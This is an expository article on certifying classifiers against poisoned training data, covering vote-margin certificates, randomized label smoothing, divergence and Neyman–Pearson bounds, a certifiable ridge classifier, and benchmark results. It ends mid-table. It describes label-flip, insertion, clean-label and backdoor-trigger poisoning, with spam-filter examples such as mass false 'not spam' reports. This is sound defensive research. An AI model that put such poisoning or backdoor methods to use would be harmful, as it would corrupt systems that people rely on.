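# Certified robustness to poisoned training data from randomized labels and nearest-neighbor votes

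## What a certificate against poisoned training data guarantees

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into classes. Data poisoning means changing those examples so that the trained classifier makes wrong predictions. For some classifiers, a defender can produce a certificate, which is a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same even if an attacker had changed a limited number of training examples.

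Spam filters are vulnerable to poisoned training data because they learn partly from users, who mark messages as spam or as wanted mail, and anyone can open an account. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, some of the most advanced spammer groups reported masses of spam as "not spam" in Gmail, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Each false report can put a wrong label into the training data.

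An attacker can also do harm with correctly labeled data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time, by sending it spam that contained long lists of ordinary words. Training on these messages raised the spam score of every word in them. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. A second attack targeted single messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 changed the classification of 60% of the 20 target messages, even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in each target.

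These two attacks differ in their aim. The first degrades the model for everyone and the second picks a victim, a distinction that *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) draws as untargeted against targeted poisoning. Attacks also differ in what the attacker does to the data. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define most of the basic moves, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the last two kinds of attack below:

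- A label flip changes the label of one training example and leaves its input untouched.
- An insertion adds an example of the attacker's choosing.
- A deletion removes an example.
- A modification rewrites the input of an existing example, its label or both, which amounts to a deletion followed by an insertion.
- In a clean-label attack the attacker controls inputs while somebody else supplies the labels. Malware authors are in this position when they submit files that antivirus tools then label.
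- In a backdoor attack the attacker plants a pattern, the trigger, in some training examples, often with a false label. Later the attacker puts the same trigger into a test input, and the model returns the class the attacker wanted. Inputs without the trigger usually get their normal predictions, so the damage is hard to notice.

### From average error to a single prediction

Early guarantees against poisoning concerned a classifier's average test loss. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an approximate upper limit on the test loss that any attacker can cause by adding points, when the defender discards outliers from the training data and fits a classifier to the rest. The limit assumes that the dataset is large enough for training error to track test error, and that discarding outliers has little effect on the clean data. With 30% poisoned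 data added, the limit for an idealized defender who knows the true center of each class was 7% error on MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, and 10% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs. When the defender had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison drove the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%.

MNIST-1-7 has 2,163 test images, so an error of 7% allows about 150 mistakes, and the bound doesn't identify which images those are. A provider who wants the filter to keep working for most mail may find that acceptable, but it doesn't help the bidder whose one message a rival wants to block. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, citing loans and parole as decisions where each person needs a guarantee. They assumed an attacker who may design a separate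 attack for every test input, and they built a classifier that gives a guarantee with each prediction. A few months earlier, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) had published pointwise proofs of this kind for decision trees, an existing type of model, in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*.

A pointwise certificate is a proof, for one test input, that the prediction does not change under any allowed attack up to a stated size. Write f(D, x) for the class that a learning procedure assigns to the input x after training on the data D. A certificate of size r establishes that

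f(D′, x) = f(D, x) for every dataset D′ that differs from D by at most r allowed changes.

The number r is the certified radius of that prediction. The function f covers both training and prediction, so the certificate applies only to a particular procedure and dataset, and a filter retrained every week needs new certificates every week. The certificate also covers only the allowed kind of change, so a radius of 50 label flips gives no guarantee against 50 insertions. Most of this work concerns classifiers, though *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to generated text and to AI agents' choice of software tools.

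Brute force is not a practical way to obtain such a proof. Drews and colleagues consider a toy dataset of 13 examples, up to two of which an attacker may have contributed. Checking every possible removal requires training 92 decision trees. With 1,000 examples and up to ten removals, it requires about 10²³. A usable certificate therefore has to exploit some structure in the learning procedure, and the resulting bound is often loose. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) accordingly defines a certificate as a lower bound on the change needed to alter a prediction. A certified radius of 0 may mean that the prediction is fragile, or that the proof was too weak to show that it is robust.

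An attack gives an upper bound on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound. If someone finds 23 label flips that change a prediction, its true robustness is below 23. Rosenfeld and colleagues report both kinds of evidence for Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images. Their attack on an ordinary undefended network changed more than 99% of the test predictions with at most 23 label flips each, about 1.3% of the labels. They call the attack rudimentary, so the network may be even less robust. Their own classifier got 81.3% of the test images right with a guarantee against any 23 flips.

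That 81.3% is a certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that carry a guarantee against r changes. Suppose a filter classifies four of five test emails correctly, with certified radii of 12, 5, 3 and 0, and misclassifies the fifth, with a radius of 9. Its certified accuracy at r = 0 is 80%, the same as its ordinary accuracy. It is 60% at r = 3, 40% at r = 5, 20% at r = 12 and zero beyond that. The fifth email never counts, whatever its radius. No single attack of r changes can push accuracy on the test inputs below the certified accuracy at r.

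### Stability and correctness

The fifth email has a valid certificate for a wrong answer because a pointwise certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." Gao and colleagues define certificates to hold for right and wrong predictions alike, and point out that a learner usually cannot determine whether its prediction is right.

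A large radius alone proves very little. A filter that calls every message legitimate is immune to any amount of poisoning. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot this constant classifier as a reference line, at 50% certified accuracy for two balanced classes and 10% for ten, at every radius r. Where a method's certified accuracy has fallen to that line, it guarantees no more accuracy than always guessing the same class.

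Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, regard stability as too weak a goal and offer predictions that are certain to be correct as long as the attacker has corrupted no more than a given fraction of the data. This guarantee is more desirable, but in its basic form it assumes that the true rule separating the classes belongs to a family of rules fixed in advance, such as all straight-line boundaries. Nobody can be sure this holds for a spam filter, because what counts as spam depends on the recipient. A stability certificate does not need this assumption because it concerns only the learning procedure and the data it was run on.

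### From a margin of votes to a number of changes

Most certificates rely on a vote. Suppose 21 voters judge an email, and 14 vote for spam and 7 for legitimate mail. An attacker who controls one voter does the most damage by switching that vote from spam to legitimate, which narrows the gap by two. With three corrupted voters, the count is 11 to 10 and the prediction is still spam. With four, it is 10 to 11 and the prediction changes to legitimate.

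In general, let the winning class have s_a votes and the runner-up s_b. The winner survives t corrupted voters whenever s_a − t > s_b + t, so it is sure to survive up to

⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, state this rule for majority votes of any kind. With 14 votes against 7 it gives ⌈7/2⌉ − 1 = 3, as in the count above. Classes behind the runner-up do not enter the formula, because an attacker would need even more votes to lift one of them to the top. An even gap can end in a tie: four corrupted voters turn 14 against 6 into 10 against 10. The formula treats that tie as a loss, although a fixed tie-breaking rule that favors the winner would save the prediction.

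The certified radius depends on how many voters a single training change can corrupt. If one change can corrupt only one voter, the count of 14 to 7 gives a certified radius of 3. If it can corrupt two, the radius drops to 1. A nearest-neighbor classifier lets the training examples closest to the input vote with their labels, so one change can corrupt at most one vote. Randomized smoothing over labels predicts the class chosen most often by models trained on randomly flipped labels, so the voters are all the models that the random flipping could produce. An attacker's flip slightly changes the probabilities of many votes, and the certificate comes from a limit on how much r flips can change the winning class's share of the votes.

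People shorten the name of that second method to "label smoothing", which causes confusion because most machine-learning practitioners know label smoothing as a training trick that softens the target labels. With ten classes, for example, the target probability might be 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. The network trains once on these soft targets, and no certificate results. In randomized smoothing, every label stays a definite class, and the defender's noise changes it to another with some probability q, independently for each example and each imagined training run. The guarantee depends on the vote across those runs.

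### When the data in hand may already be poisoned

The definition of a certificate starts from a dataset D and covers the changes an attacker could make to it. A defender usually has only data that may already be poisoned, such as spam reports that may include false ones, and will never see the clean dataset.

The certificate still works because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If an attacker made m changes to the unseen clean data C to produce the data in hand D, undoing those changes turns D back into C in m steps. If the defender trains on D and certifies a prediction with a radius of at least m, the certificate covers C, so training on C would have given the same prediction. The defender does not need to know which examples are false. Drews and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who may have contributed ten unknown training points. If the prediction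 is the same for the full dataset and for every version of it with ten points missing, it does not depend on whether the attacker took part.

Their example also shows that the certificate must cover the changes that would undo the attack. If an attacker inserts training examples, the defender needs a certificate against deletions, and if the attacker deletes them, the defender needs one against insertions. This distinction doesn't matter for label flips, because undoing a flip takes another flip.

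Suppose each training change corrupts one of the 21 votes and the clean data would have given 14 votes for spam.

| Changes by the attacker | Votes for spam | Votes for legitimate | Prediction | Certified radius on the data in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 7 | spam | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | spam | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | legitimate | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 17 | legitimate | 6 |

With three changes, the attacker fails to alter the prediction but removes its certificate. Balcan and colleagues note that under their own guarantees, too, an attacker can target an input so that the learner can report only low confidence. For a spam filter, this could mean many uncertified predictions, which is a nuisance if a person has to review them.

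Creating a false certificate is harder. In the last row, ten changes have altered the prediction, and the wrong answer has a radius of 6. If m changes alter a prediction, the radius on the poisoned data must be less than m, because otherwise the clean data would fall within that radius and the two predictions would agree. But a defender who believes that the attacker made at most six changes would wrongly take the radius of 6 as proof that the message is clean.

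So the defender has to estimate m independently of the certificate. Ordinary security measures can help, such as limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, which Bursztein recommends. If every account may submit at most five labels and a prediction has a certified radius of 40 label flips, eight hostile accounts cannot have altered it by mislabeling mail that others sent. But Bursztein also describes a busy black market in accounts, and the guarantee does not cover a spammer who buys nine, since they could submit 45 false labels.

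## How random label noise gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing began as a defense against changes to the test input. An attacker can often make a neural network misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of the image, each with different random noise added to its pixels, and return the most common prediction. A small alteration barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

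Their theorem guarantees that, with two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no alteration shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) changes the prediction. The vote share p is the probability that the classifier outputs the winning class under the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed length is 0.64. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of their classifiers reached 49% certified accuracy against alterations of length up to 0.5.

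The proof assumes nothing about the network and uses only the vote share and the two noise distributions, one centered on the original image and one on the altered image. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw that it therefore also applies to functions other than trained classifiers, and to noise on something other than a test input. If the learning procedure, the training inputs and one test input are fixed, the prediction depends only on the training labels, so "train, then predict" is a single function that takes a list of n labels and returns a class. Adding noise to those labels limits the effect of an attacker flipping them, just as adding noise to pixels limits the effect of an attacker altering an image.

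With two classes, the flip probability q is below one half. For a spam filter, the vote share p is now the probability that a filter trained on freshly flipped labels puts a given email in the majority class.

Let μ be the distribution of noisy label lists produced from the original labels, and ρ the distribution produced after an attacker flips r labels. Any list that can occur under μ can also occur under ρ, and the attack affects the vote only by changing the lists' probabilities. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore define a smoothing guarantee by a distance between μ and ρ and a function f of the vote share p. The winner must be the same under both distributions whenever the distance is at most f(p). In the theorem for images, the distance is the length of the alteration divided by σ, and f(p) is Φ⁻¹(p). For label noise, the strength of the certificate depends on the choice of distance.

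### A simple bound from the distance between noise distributions

One convenient distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence of ρ from μ is the average, over draws from ρ, of the logarithm of the ratio of ρ's probability to μ's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. All logarithms here are natural.

Start with a single label that the attacker changed from "spam" to "legitimate". Under ρ the noisy label is "legitimate" with probability 1−q and "spam" with probability q. Under μ the two probabilities are the other way round. The divergence for this label is

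(1−q) log((1−q)/q) + q log(q/(1−q)) = (1−2q) log((1−q)/q).

A label that the attacker left alone has the same distribution under μ and ρ and contributes nothing. Because the defender flips labels independently, the contributions add up, and for r changed labels

KL(ρ‖μ) = r(1−2q) log((1−q)/q).

The size of the training set does not appear, and it does not matter which labels the attacker chose.

The next step turns this divergence between label lists into a limit on the change in the vote. The data-processing inequality, which Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, use throughout their proofs, says that no processing of two random quantities can increase the divergence between them. Training a model and classifying one email is such processing. Suppose the winning class has probability p before the attack and p′ after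 it. Then

p′ log(p′/p) + (1−p′) log((1−p′)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(ρ‖μ).

With two classes, the attacker needs to push p′ down to one half. The left side grows as p′ falls from p, and at p′ = ½ it equals −½ log(4p(1−p)). An attack whose divergence is smaller than this value cannot change the prediction. Inserting the formula for the divergence and solving for r gives the certificate:

r ≤ log(4p(1−p)) / (2(1−2q) log(q/(1−q))).

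The numerator and the denominator are both negative, so the bound is positive. Rosenfeld and colleagues credit the function −½ log(4p(1−p)) to Dvijotham and colleagues, who derived it in 2020 for smoothing in general.

At q = 0.1, each flip adds 0.8 × log 9 ≈ 1.758 to the divergence. Certifying robustness to one flip requires 4p(1−p) to be at most e^(−3.516) ≈ 0.0297, so the vote share p must be at least about 0.9925. For two flips, it must be at least about 0.99978.

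More classes make the guarantee more expensive. With K classes, a flipped label moves to one of the other K−1 classes with equal probability, and the same derivation gives a divergence of

r(1 − Kq/(K−1)) log((1−q)(K−1)/q).

With ten classes and q = 0.1 this is 3.91 per flip, more than twice the value for two classes. The noise hides a flip poorly because it produces the attacker's chosen class only once in 90 draws. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) still includes this multi-class scheme among the methods for certifying the individual models of an ensemble.

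### The best bound for an unknown learner

The divergence reduces the difference between μ and ρ to one number, which loses information. A stronger bound follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Cohen and colleagues used an argument of this kind for Gaussian noise. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extends it to discrete inputs, and this version also covers lists of labels.

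Suppose the defender knows only p about the learner. The noisy label lists that lead the learner to the losing class have a total probability of 1−p under μ. The worst learner is the one for which the attack raises this total the most. If that learner keeps its prediction under the attack, so does every learner with the same vote share.

To find it, consider only the r labels that the attacker changed, since the probabilities for all other labels cancel. Let d be the number of these r places where the noisy list agrees with the original labels. Starting from the original labels, each place agrees with probability 1−q, so d follows a binomial distribution with r trials and success probability 1−q. Starting from the attacked labels, the success probability is q. The attack multiplies the probability of a given list by

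((1−q)/q)^(r−2d).

This factor is largest at d = 0, where the noisy list agrees with the attacker in every contested place. The worst learner therefore returns the losing class for lists with d = 0, then d = 1, and so on, until these lists have total probability 1−p under μ. The defender adds up the probability of the same lists under ρ. If the sum is below one half, r flips cannot change the prediction.

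For one flip at q = 0.1, the attack raises the probability of the lists with d = 0 from 0.1 to 0.9, a factor of nine. At p = 0.96, the losing class has a share of 0.04, which can grow to at most 0.36, so the prediction does not change. At p = 0.94, its share of 0.06 can grow to 0.54, which is enough to change the prediction. The break-even point is a losing share of 0.5/9 ≈ 0.0556, which corresponds to a vote share of 0.9444.

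The same calculation gives a closed form for small r. The lists with d = 0 have total probability q^r under μ and (1−q)^r under ρ. As long as (1−q)^r is at least one half, the losing class can reach one half within this group alone, where the attack multiplies every probability by ((1−q)/q)^r. The tight bound therefore certifies r flips when

1−p ≤ ½ · (q/(1−q))^r.

At equality the worst learner produces an exact tie, so the rule for breaking ties must favor the current winner. At q = 0.1 the condition on r holds for up to six flips, because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478. For larger r the formula still gives a valid certificate, but it is stricter than necessary. For seven flips it allows a losing share of at most 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, while the full procedure, which continues to the lists with d = 1, allows up to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷.

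At a vote share of 0.995, the simple bound gives log(0.0199)/(−3.516) ≈ 1.11 and so certifies one flip. The tight bound certifies two, because the losing share of 0.005 is below ½ · 9⁻² ≈ 0.0062. Certifying three would require a losing share of at most ½ · 9⁻³ ≈ 0.00069.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the bounds at q = 0.4 and found that the tight one certifies about twice as many flips. This is because, for large r, the tight bound tolerates a losing share that shrinks roughly like e^(−rk), where k is the divergence per flip, while the simple bound tolerates one that shrinks like e^(−2rk). For a few flips at q = 0.1, the gain is smaller, a factor of about 1.6.

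The thresholds need to be computed only once, since they depend on q and r and not on the data or the learner. This computation can still be slow for image inputs. Lee and colleagues used exact integers because the probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, and they needed about four days for each radius and noise level on ImageNet-sized images. The computation is easier for label noise. Rose and Oprea sort the noisy lists into at most 2r+1 groups. Within each group, the attack multiplies every probability by the same factor, and the calculation does not depend on the number of training examples.

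The bound is tight in the sense that the vote share alone can't guarantee more, but a particular learner may be more robust than the bound guarantees. Lee and colleagues tested this for a smoothed network on black-and-white images of digits by trying every possible change of up to two pixels. The network withstood all of them on 92.6% of the test images, but the certificate guaranteed this for only 77.4%.

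### How much noise to add

If the vote share stayed the same, more noise would always strengthen the guarantee. The table gives the number of flips each bound certifies at p = 0.95.

| Flip probability q | Simple bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 17 |

The vote share depends on q because the learner trains on the noisy labels. At q = ½, μ and ρ are identical, so an attack has no effect, but the labels are uniformly random and the model learns nothing from them. At q = 0, the model learns from the given labels unchanged, and the vote is unanimous if training involves no other randomness. But an attacked list of labels then has probability zero under μ, so the unanimous vote gives no information about what the learner would do with that list.

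The best value lies in between and depends on how fast the majority erodes as labels become less reliable. In experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, it varied widely. On the photographs of dogs and fish, q = 0.0001 gave the highest certified accuracy against ten or more flips. On the handwritten ones and sevens, the best of their settings against 1,000 flips was q = 0.475, which makes the labels only slightly more reliable than coin tosses. They concluded that a learner whose predictions change after a few flips needs less noise, because heavy noise reduces its votes to chance.

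Rose and Oprea had less success with label noise when they combined it with noise on the inputs and random subsets of the training data. The combination improved on random subsets alone for two-class tasks but not for ten-class tasks. Their explanation is that a noisy image still contains a lot of usable information in its many pixels, while the learner has only the label to identify the image's class.

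### The cost of estimating the vote share

Both bounds require p, which nobody can calculate for a neural network because it is an average over all 2ⁿ possible lists of labels. The defender instead estimates p by training many networks, each on freshly flipped labels, and counting their votes. A higher p never lowers the certified radius, so the defender can use a lower confidence limit for p and obtain a certificate that holds with the chosen confidence.

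The most favorable outcome is a unanimous vote. In that case, Cohen and colleagues give a lower limit of α^(1/N) on p, where N is the number of samples and α is the probability of error the defender accepts. If p were any lower, the probability of N agreeing votes would be below α.

If 10,000 trained models all agree, the lower limit on the winning label's share at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99931, so the losing share could be as high as 0.000691. With q = 0.1, the tight bound certifies two flips if the losing share is below 0.00617 and three if it is below 0.000686. It therefore certifies two flips here and narrowly misses the third, while the simple bound certifies one.

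Any votes for the losing class weaken the certificate. Suppose the winning class's true vote share is 0.995, which would certify two flips, and 50 of the 10,000 models vote for the losing class, as expected. The 99.9% upper confidence limit on the losing share is then about 0.0076, which certifies only one flip.

For each radius, the table shows the vote share needed at q = 0.1 and, for the tight bound, how many models must vote unanimously to establish that share with 99.9% confidence.

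| Flips certified | Vote share needed, simple bound | Vote share needed, tight bound | Unanimous models needed, tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9925 | 0.9444 | 121 |
| 2 | 0.99978 | 0.9938 | 1,116 |
| 3 | 0.9999934 | 0.99931 | 10,069 |
| 4 | 0.9999998 | 0.999924 | about 90,600 |
| 5 | 0.999999994 | 0.9999915 | about 816,000 |
| 6 | 0.9999999998 | 0.99999906 | about 7.3 million |

Each further flip multiplies the number of models by nine. Beyond six flips the factor varies, and over many flips it averages about 5.8.

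Smoothing test inputs has the same limit, but each sample takes little computation because it requires only one run of a trained network. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to draw 100,000 samples for each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With label noise, each sample requires a complete training run, and Rosenfeld calls the sampling approach "wildly intractable".

The defender can use the same models for every test input, since the label noise does not depend on which email the filter will classify. Rose and Oprea do this with 10,000 networks for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They divide a total error probability of 0.1% among all test inputs and classes, so all the certificates hold at once with probability at least 99.9%. If all 10,000 models agreed on one of 2,163 test inputs with two classes, this division would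 lower the limit on p from 0.99931 to 0.99847, which still certifies two flips at q = 0.1. They can train so many networks because each one trains on only a small random sample of the data, often 30 to 300 examples for MNIST.

More noise raises the maximum number of label flips that can be certified. At q = 0.4, a unanimous vote of 10,000 models certifies 36 flips even under the simple bound. But models trained with about 40% of their labels wrong would all agree only on an exceptionally easy input.

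Sampling fails at low noise levels. Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained their guarantee against 23 flips on the dog and fish photographs with q = 0.0001 and the simple bound. A prediction gets that certificate only if the losing class has a vote share of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. No feasible number of trained networks could establish this. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead used a linear classifier, for which a formula bounds the vote share directly.

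## A linear classifier that can be certified without sampling

Rosenfeld and colleagues (ICML 2020) avoided training thousands of models by using a classifier whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights do not depend on the labels, so random label noise turns the prediction into a sum of independent random terms. A formula gives an upper bound on the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold, so the certificate holds with certainty instead of with 99.9% confidence.

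### The prediction as a weighted sum of labels

The algorithm starts from fixed features, a list of k numbers describing each input. They may come from a neural network trained on a related task, or from a method that uses the training inputs without their labels. In both cases, flipping training labels doesn't change the features.

Let X be the table of features, with one row for each of the n training examples, and let y be the list of labels, each 0 or 1. Ridge regression looks for coefficients β that predict the labels from the features with a small squared error. It adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of β, which keeps the coefficients stable when some features nearly duplicate others. The solution has a closed form:

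β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The classifier gives a test input x with features h(x) the score h(x)β and returns class 1 if the score is at least ½. For two classes, fitting a regression to the class labels is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that often works well.

The labels enter the formula only through the last factor. Regrouping the terms gives

score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ, with α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h(x)ᵀ.

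Suppose a spam filter uses a single feature, the number of suspicious phrases. Three training emails have 3, 2 and 1 of them, λ is 1, and a new email has 4. The weights are 12/15, 8/15 and 4/15. If the first and third training emails are labeled "spam" (1) and the second is not, the score is 0.8 + 0.27 = 1.07, and the filter returns "spam". Flipping the first label lowers the score to 0.27 and reverses the prediction. Flipping the third lowers the score only to 0.8, so the prediction stays the same.

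Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ with a formula that uses the noise level and an estimate of how badly the features fit the labels. An attacker who flips labels therefore changes λ slightly, but the certificate treats λ as fixed.

### Bounding the chance that noise reverses the sum

Now the defender flips each label with probability q. If the classifier leans toward class 1, the losing share is the probability that the noisy score S is at most ½. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the tails of random sums, controls this probability. For any positive number t, S is at most ½ exactly when e^(t(½−S)) is at least 1, and the probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 cannot exceed its average. Because the flips are independent, the average is a product with one factor per training example:

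- An example with label 1 contributes q + (1−q)e^(−tαᵢ).
- An example with label 0 contributes (1−q) + qe^(−tαᵢ).

The bound B(t) is e^(t/2) times the product of these factors. It holds for every positive t, so the defender looks for the t that makes it smallest. The logarithm of B(t) is convex in t, and Newton's method finds its minimum in a few steps, each of which divides the slope by the curvature and subtracts the result from t.

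The same function with negative t bounds the probability of the opposite mistake. One search over all real t is therefore enough, and the sign of the best value t* gives the predicted class. The slope of log B at t = 0 shows why. It equals ½ minus the average noisy score, which is

(1−2q)(α₁y₁ + … + αₙyₙ) + q(α₁ + … + αₙ).

If this average lies above ½, the slope is negative, the minimum lies at a positive t and the classifier returns class 1.

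Suppose a test email has 100 relevant training emails, each with weight 0.01, and 90 of them are labeled "spam". At q = 0.1 the average noisy score is 0.82. Newton's method gives t* ≈ 198, where the bound on the losing share is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The simple bound from the previous section then gives r ≤ 35.06/3.516 ≈ 9.97, so the certified radius is 9. With 10,000 sampled models that all agree, the same bound certifies one flip.

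If neither direction yields a bound below ½, the classifier still returns the class given by the sign of t*, with a certified radius of 0. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this over abstaining so that they could measure ordinary accuracy.

### More than two classes

With K classes, each training example has K labels, a 1 for its own class and a 0 for each of the others. The weights α stay the same, and the score of a class is the sum of the weights of the examples labeled 1 for that class. For each pair of classes a and b, the algorithm bounds the probability that noise raises the score of b above that of a.

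A flipped label moves to any particular other class with probability q/(K−1), so there are now three kinds of factor:

| Label of the training example | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|
| a | (1−q)e^(−tα) + q(K−2)/(K−1) + (q/(K−1))e^(tα) |
| b | (q/(K−1))e^(−tα) + q(K−2)/(K−1) + (1−q)e^(tα) |
| any other class | (q/(K−1))e^(−tα) + 1 − 2q/(K−1) + (q/(K−1))e^(tα) |

For each class, the algorithm records the largest bound against any rival class, and it returns the class for which this largest bound is smallest. An attacker has to reverse at least one of the winning class's pairwise majorities to change the prediction, so that class's largest bound also determines the certified radius, through the multi-class divergence. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* keeps the bound for every rival separately. This gives a minimum number of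 label flips needed to move the prediction to a particular class, which matters when the classifier is one voter among many.

A certified prediction takes close to the same amount of computation as an ordinary one. The defender computes the matrix X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ once, before any test input arrives. Each test input then requires n × k multiplications for its weights, about 650,000 for the 13,007 handwritten digits and 50 features in one of the experiments below. Each Newton step goes through the n labels once. Ten classes form 45 pairs, which require 45 searches.

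### The experiments of 2020

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. They took care to get features without using the labels under attack:

- For MNIST 1/7, the ones and sevens, they trained a small network on the other eight digits and used its 50 features.
- For all ten digits of MNIST, no other digits remained to learn from. They extracted 30 components from the pixels with independent component analysis, a statistical method that needs no labels.
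- For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they used SimCLR, which trains a network to recognize altered copies of the same image.
- For Dogfish, they trained a large network on ImageNet after removing all images of dogs and fish, then compressed its features to five to avoid overfitting.
- For IMDB, a set of film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative, they averaged ready-made numerical representations of the words in each review.

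The table shows certified accuracy at the noise level that did best against 100 flips.

| Dataset | Training examples | q | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 13,007 | 0.3 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 89.2% | 50% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 52.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% | 10% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 51.7% | 50% |
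| IMDB | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.8% | 59.8% | 53.9% | 50% |

On MNIST 1/7 the certified classifier reached an ordinary accuracy of 94.5%, against 99.1% for an undefended network. To compare robustness, Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked the undefended network separately for each test image. They ranked the training labels in two ways, by distance from the test image and by estimated influence on its prediction, flipped them one at a time, and kept whichever attack needed fewer flips. With 100 flips per image, the undefended network still got 91.6% right, slightly above the 89.2% that the certificate guaranteed. With 500 flips it fell to 46.7%, while the certified classifier still guaranteed 74.7%. The comparison favors the undefended network, because a better attack could lower its accuracy further.

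The ridge penalty mattered here because without it the linear classifier certified far fewer flips, although it was almost 100% accurate on clean labels. On the full MNIST set, the penalty made little difference. Accuracy there started at only about 57% because the 30 components are poor features, but certified accuracy declined slowly. With q = 0.05, it was still 20% at 500 flips, twice that of a constant classifier.

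On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed at or above 50% for up to 175 label flips, and above 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, for up to 427. The paper's text gives the noise level as 0.12, apparently a misprint for 0.012, the only level whose results match these numbers. These CIFAR-10 results were the first multi-class results of their kind, and later results have surpassed them. In 2026, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, which also starts from SimCLR features, reported useful certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. On MNIST 1/7, Rose and Oprea have certified predictions against an attacker who changes both inputs and labels in up to 3.5% of the training data.

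Dogfish is the smallest dataset, so 100 flips amount to 5.6% of its labels. Certified accuracy was 81.3% at 23 flips and dropped below 50% only after more than four times as many. The result depends on the pretrained features. Performance was worse, though still reasonable, with features learned without labels from small patches of the Dogfish images. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and expect label-free features to do better with 10,000 or more training images.

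IMDB gave the weakest guarantees. Ordinary accuracy was about 79%, but against 200 flips, fewer than 1% of the labels, certified accuracy was lower than a constant classifier's at every noise level. Most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so the averaged features are noisy. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that less noise worked better on this dataset too, but in their results q = 0.1 did best up to 50 flips and q = 0.01 did best from 100 flips on. All seven percentages reported for q = 0.01 are multiples of 1/102, and all seven for q = 0.025 are multiples of 1/143. Those rows were probably computed from only a hundred or so of the 25,000 test reviews, which is too few to rank the noise levels.

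### Why the harder datasets needed so little noise

The noise level that worked best on MNIST 1/7 was thousands of times higher than the best level on Dogfish, where predictions change after far fewer flips. At q = 0.05, the noise flips 90 of the 1,800 Dogfish labels on average, about four times the 23 well-chosen flips that defeat nearly every prediction of an undefended network. Certified accuracy at this noise level was 93.7% against one flip, better than at q = 0.0001, but only 32.0% against 100 flips. At q = 0.0001, the noise flips 0.18 labels on average and leaves about 84% of the label lists unchanged.

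A vote can give guarantees even when most voters are copies of one another, because the Chernoff bound can measure extremely small losing shares. The earlier example of 100 emails, 90 of them labeled "spam", shows this.

| q | Bound on the losing share | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0032 | 6 |
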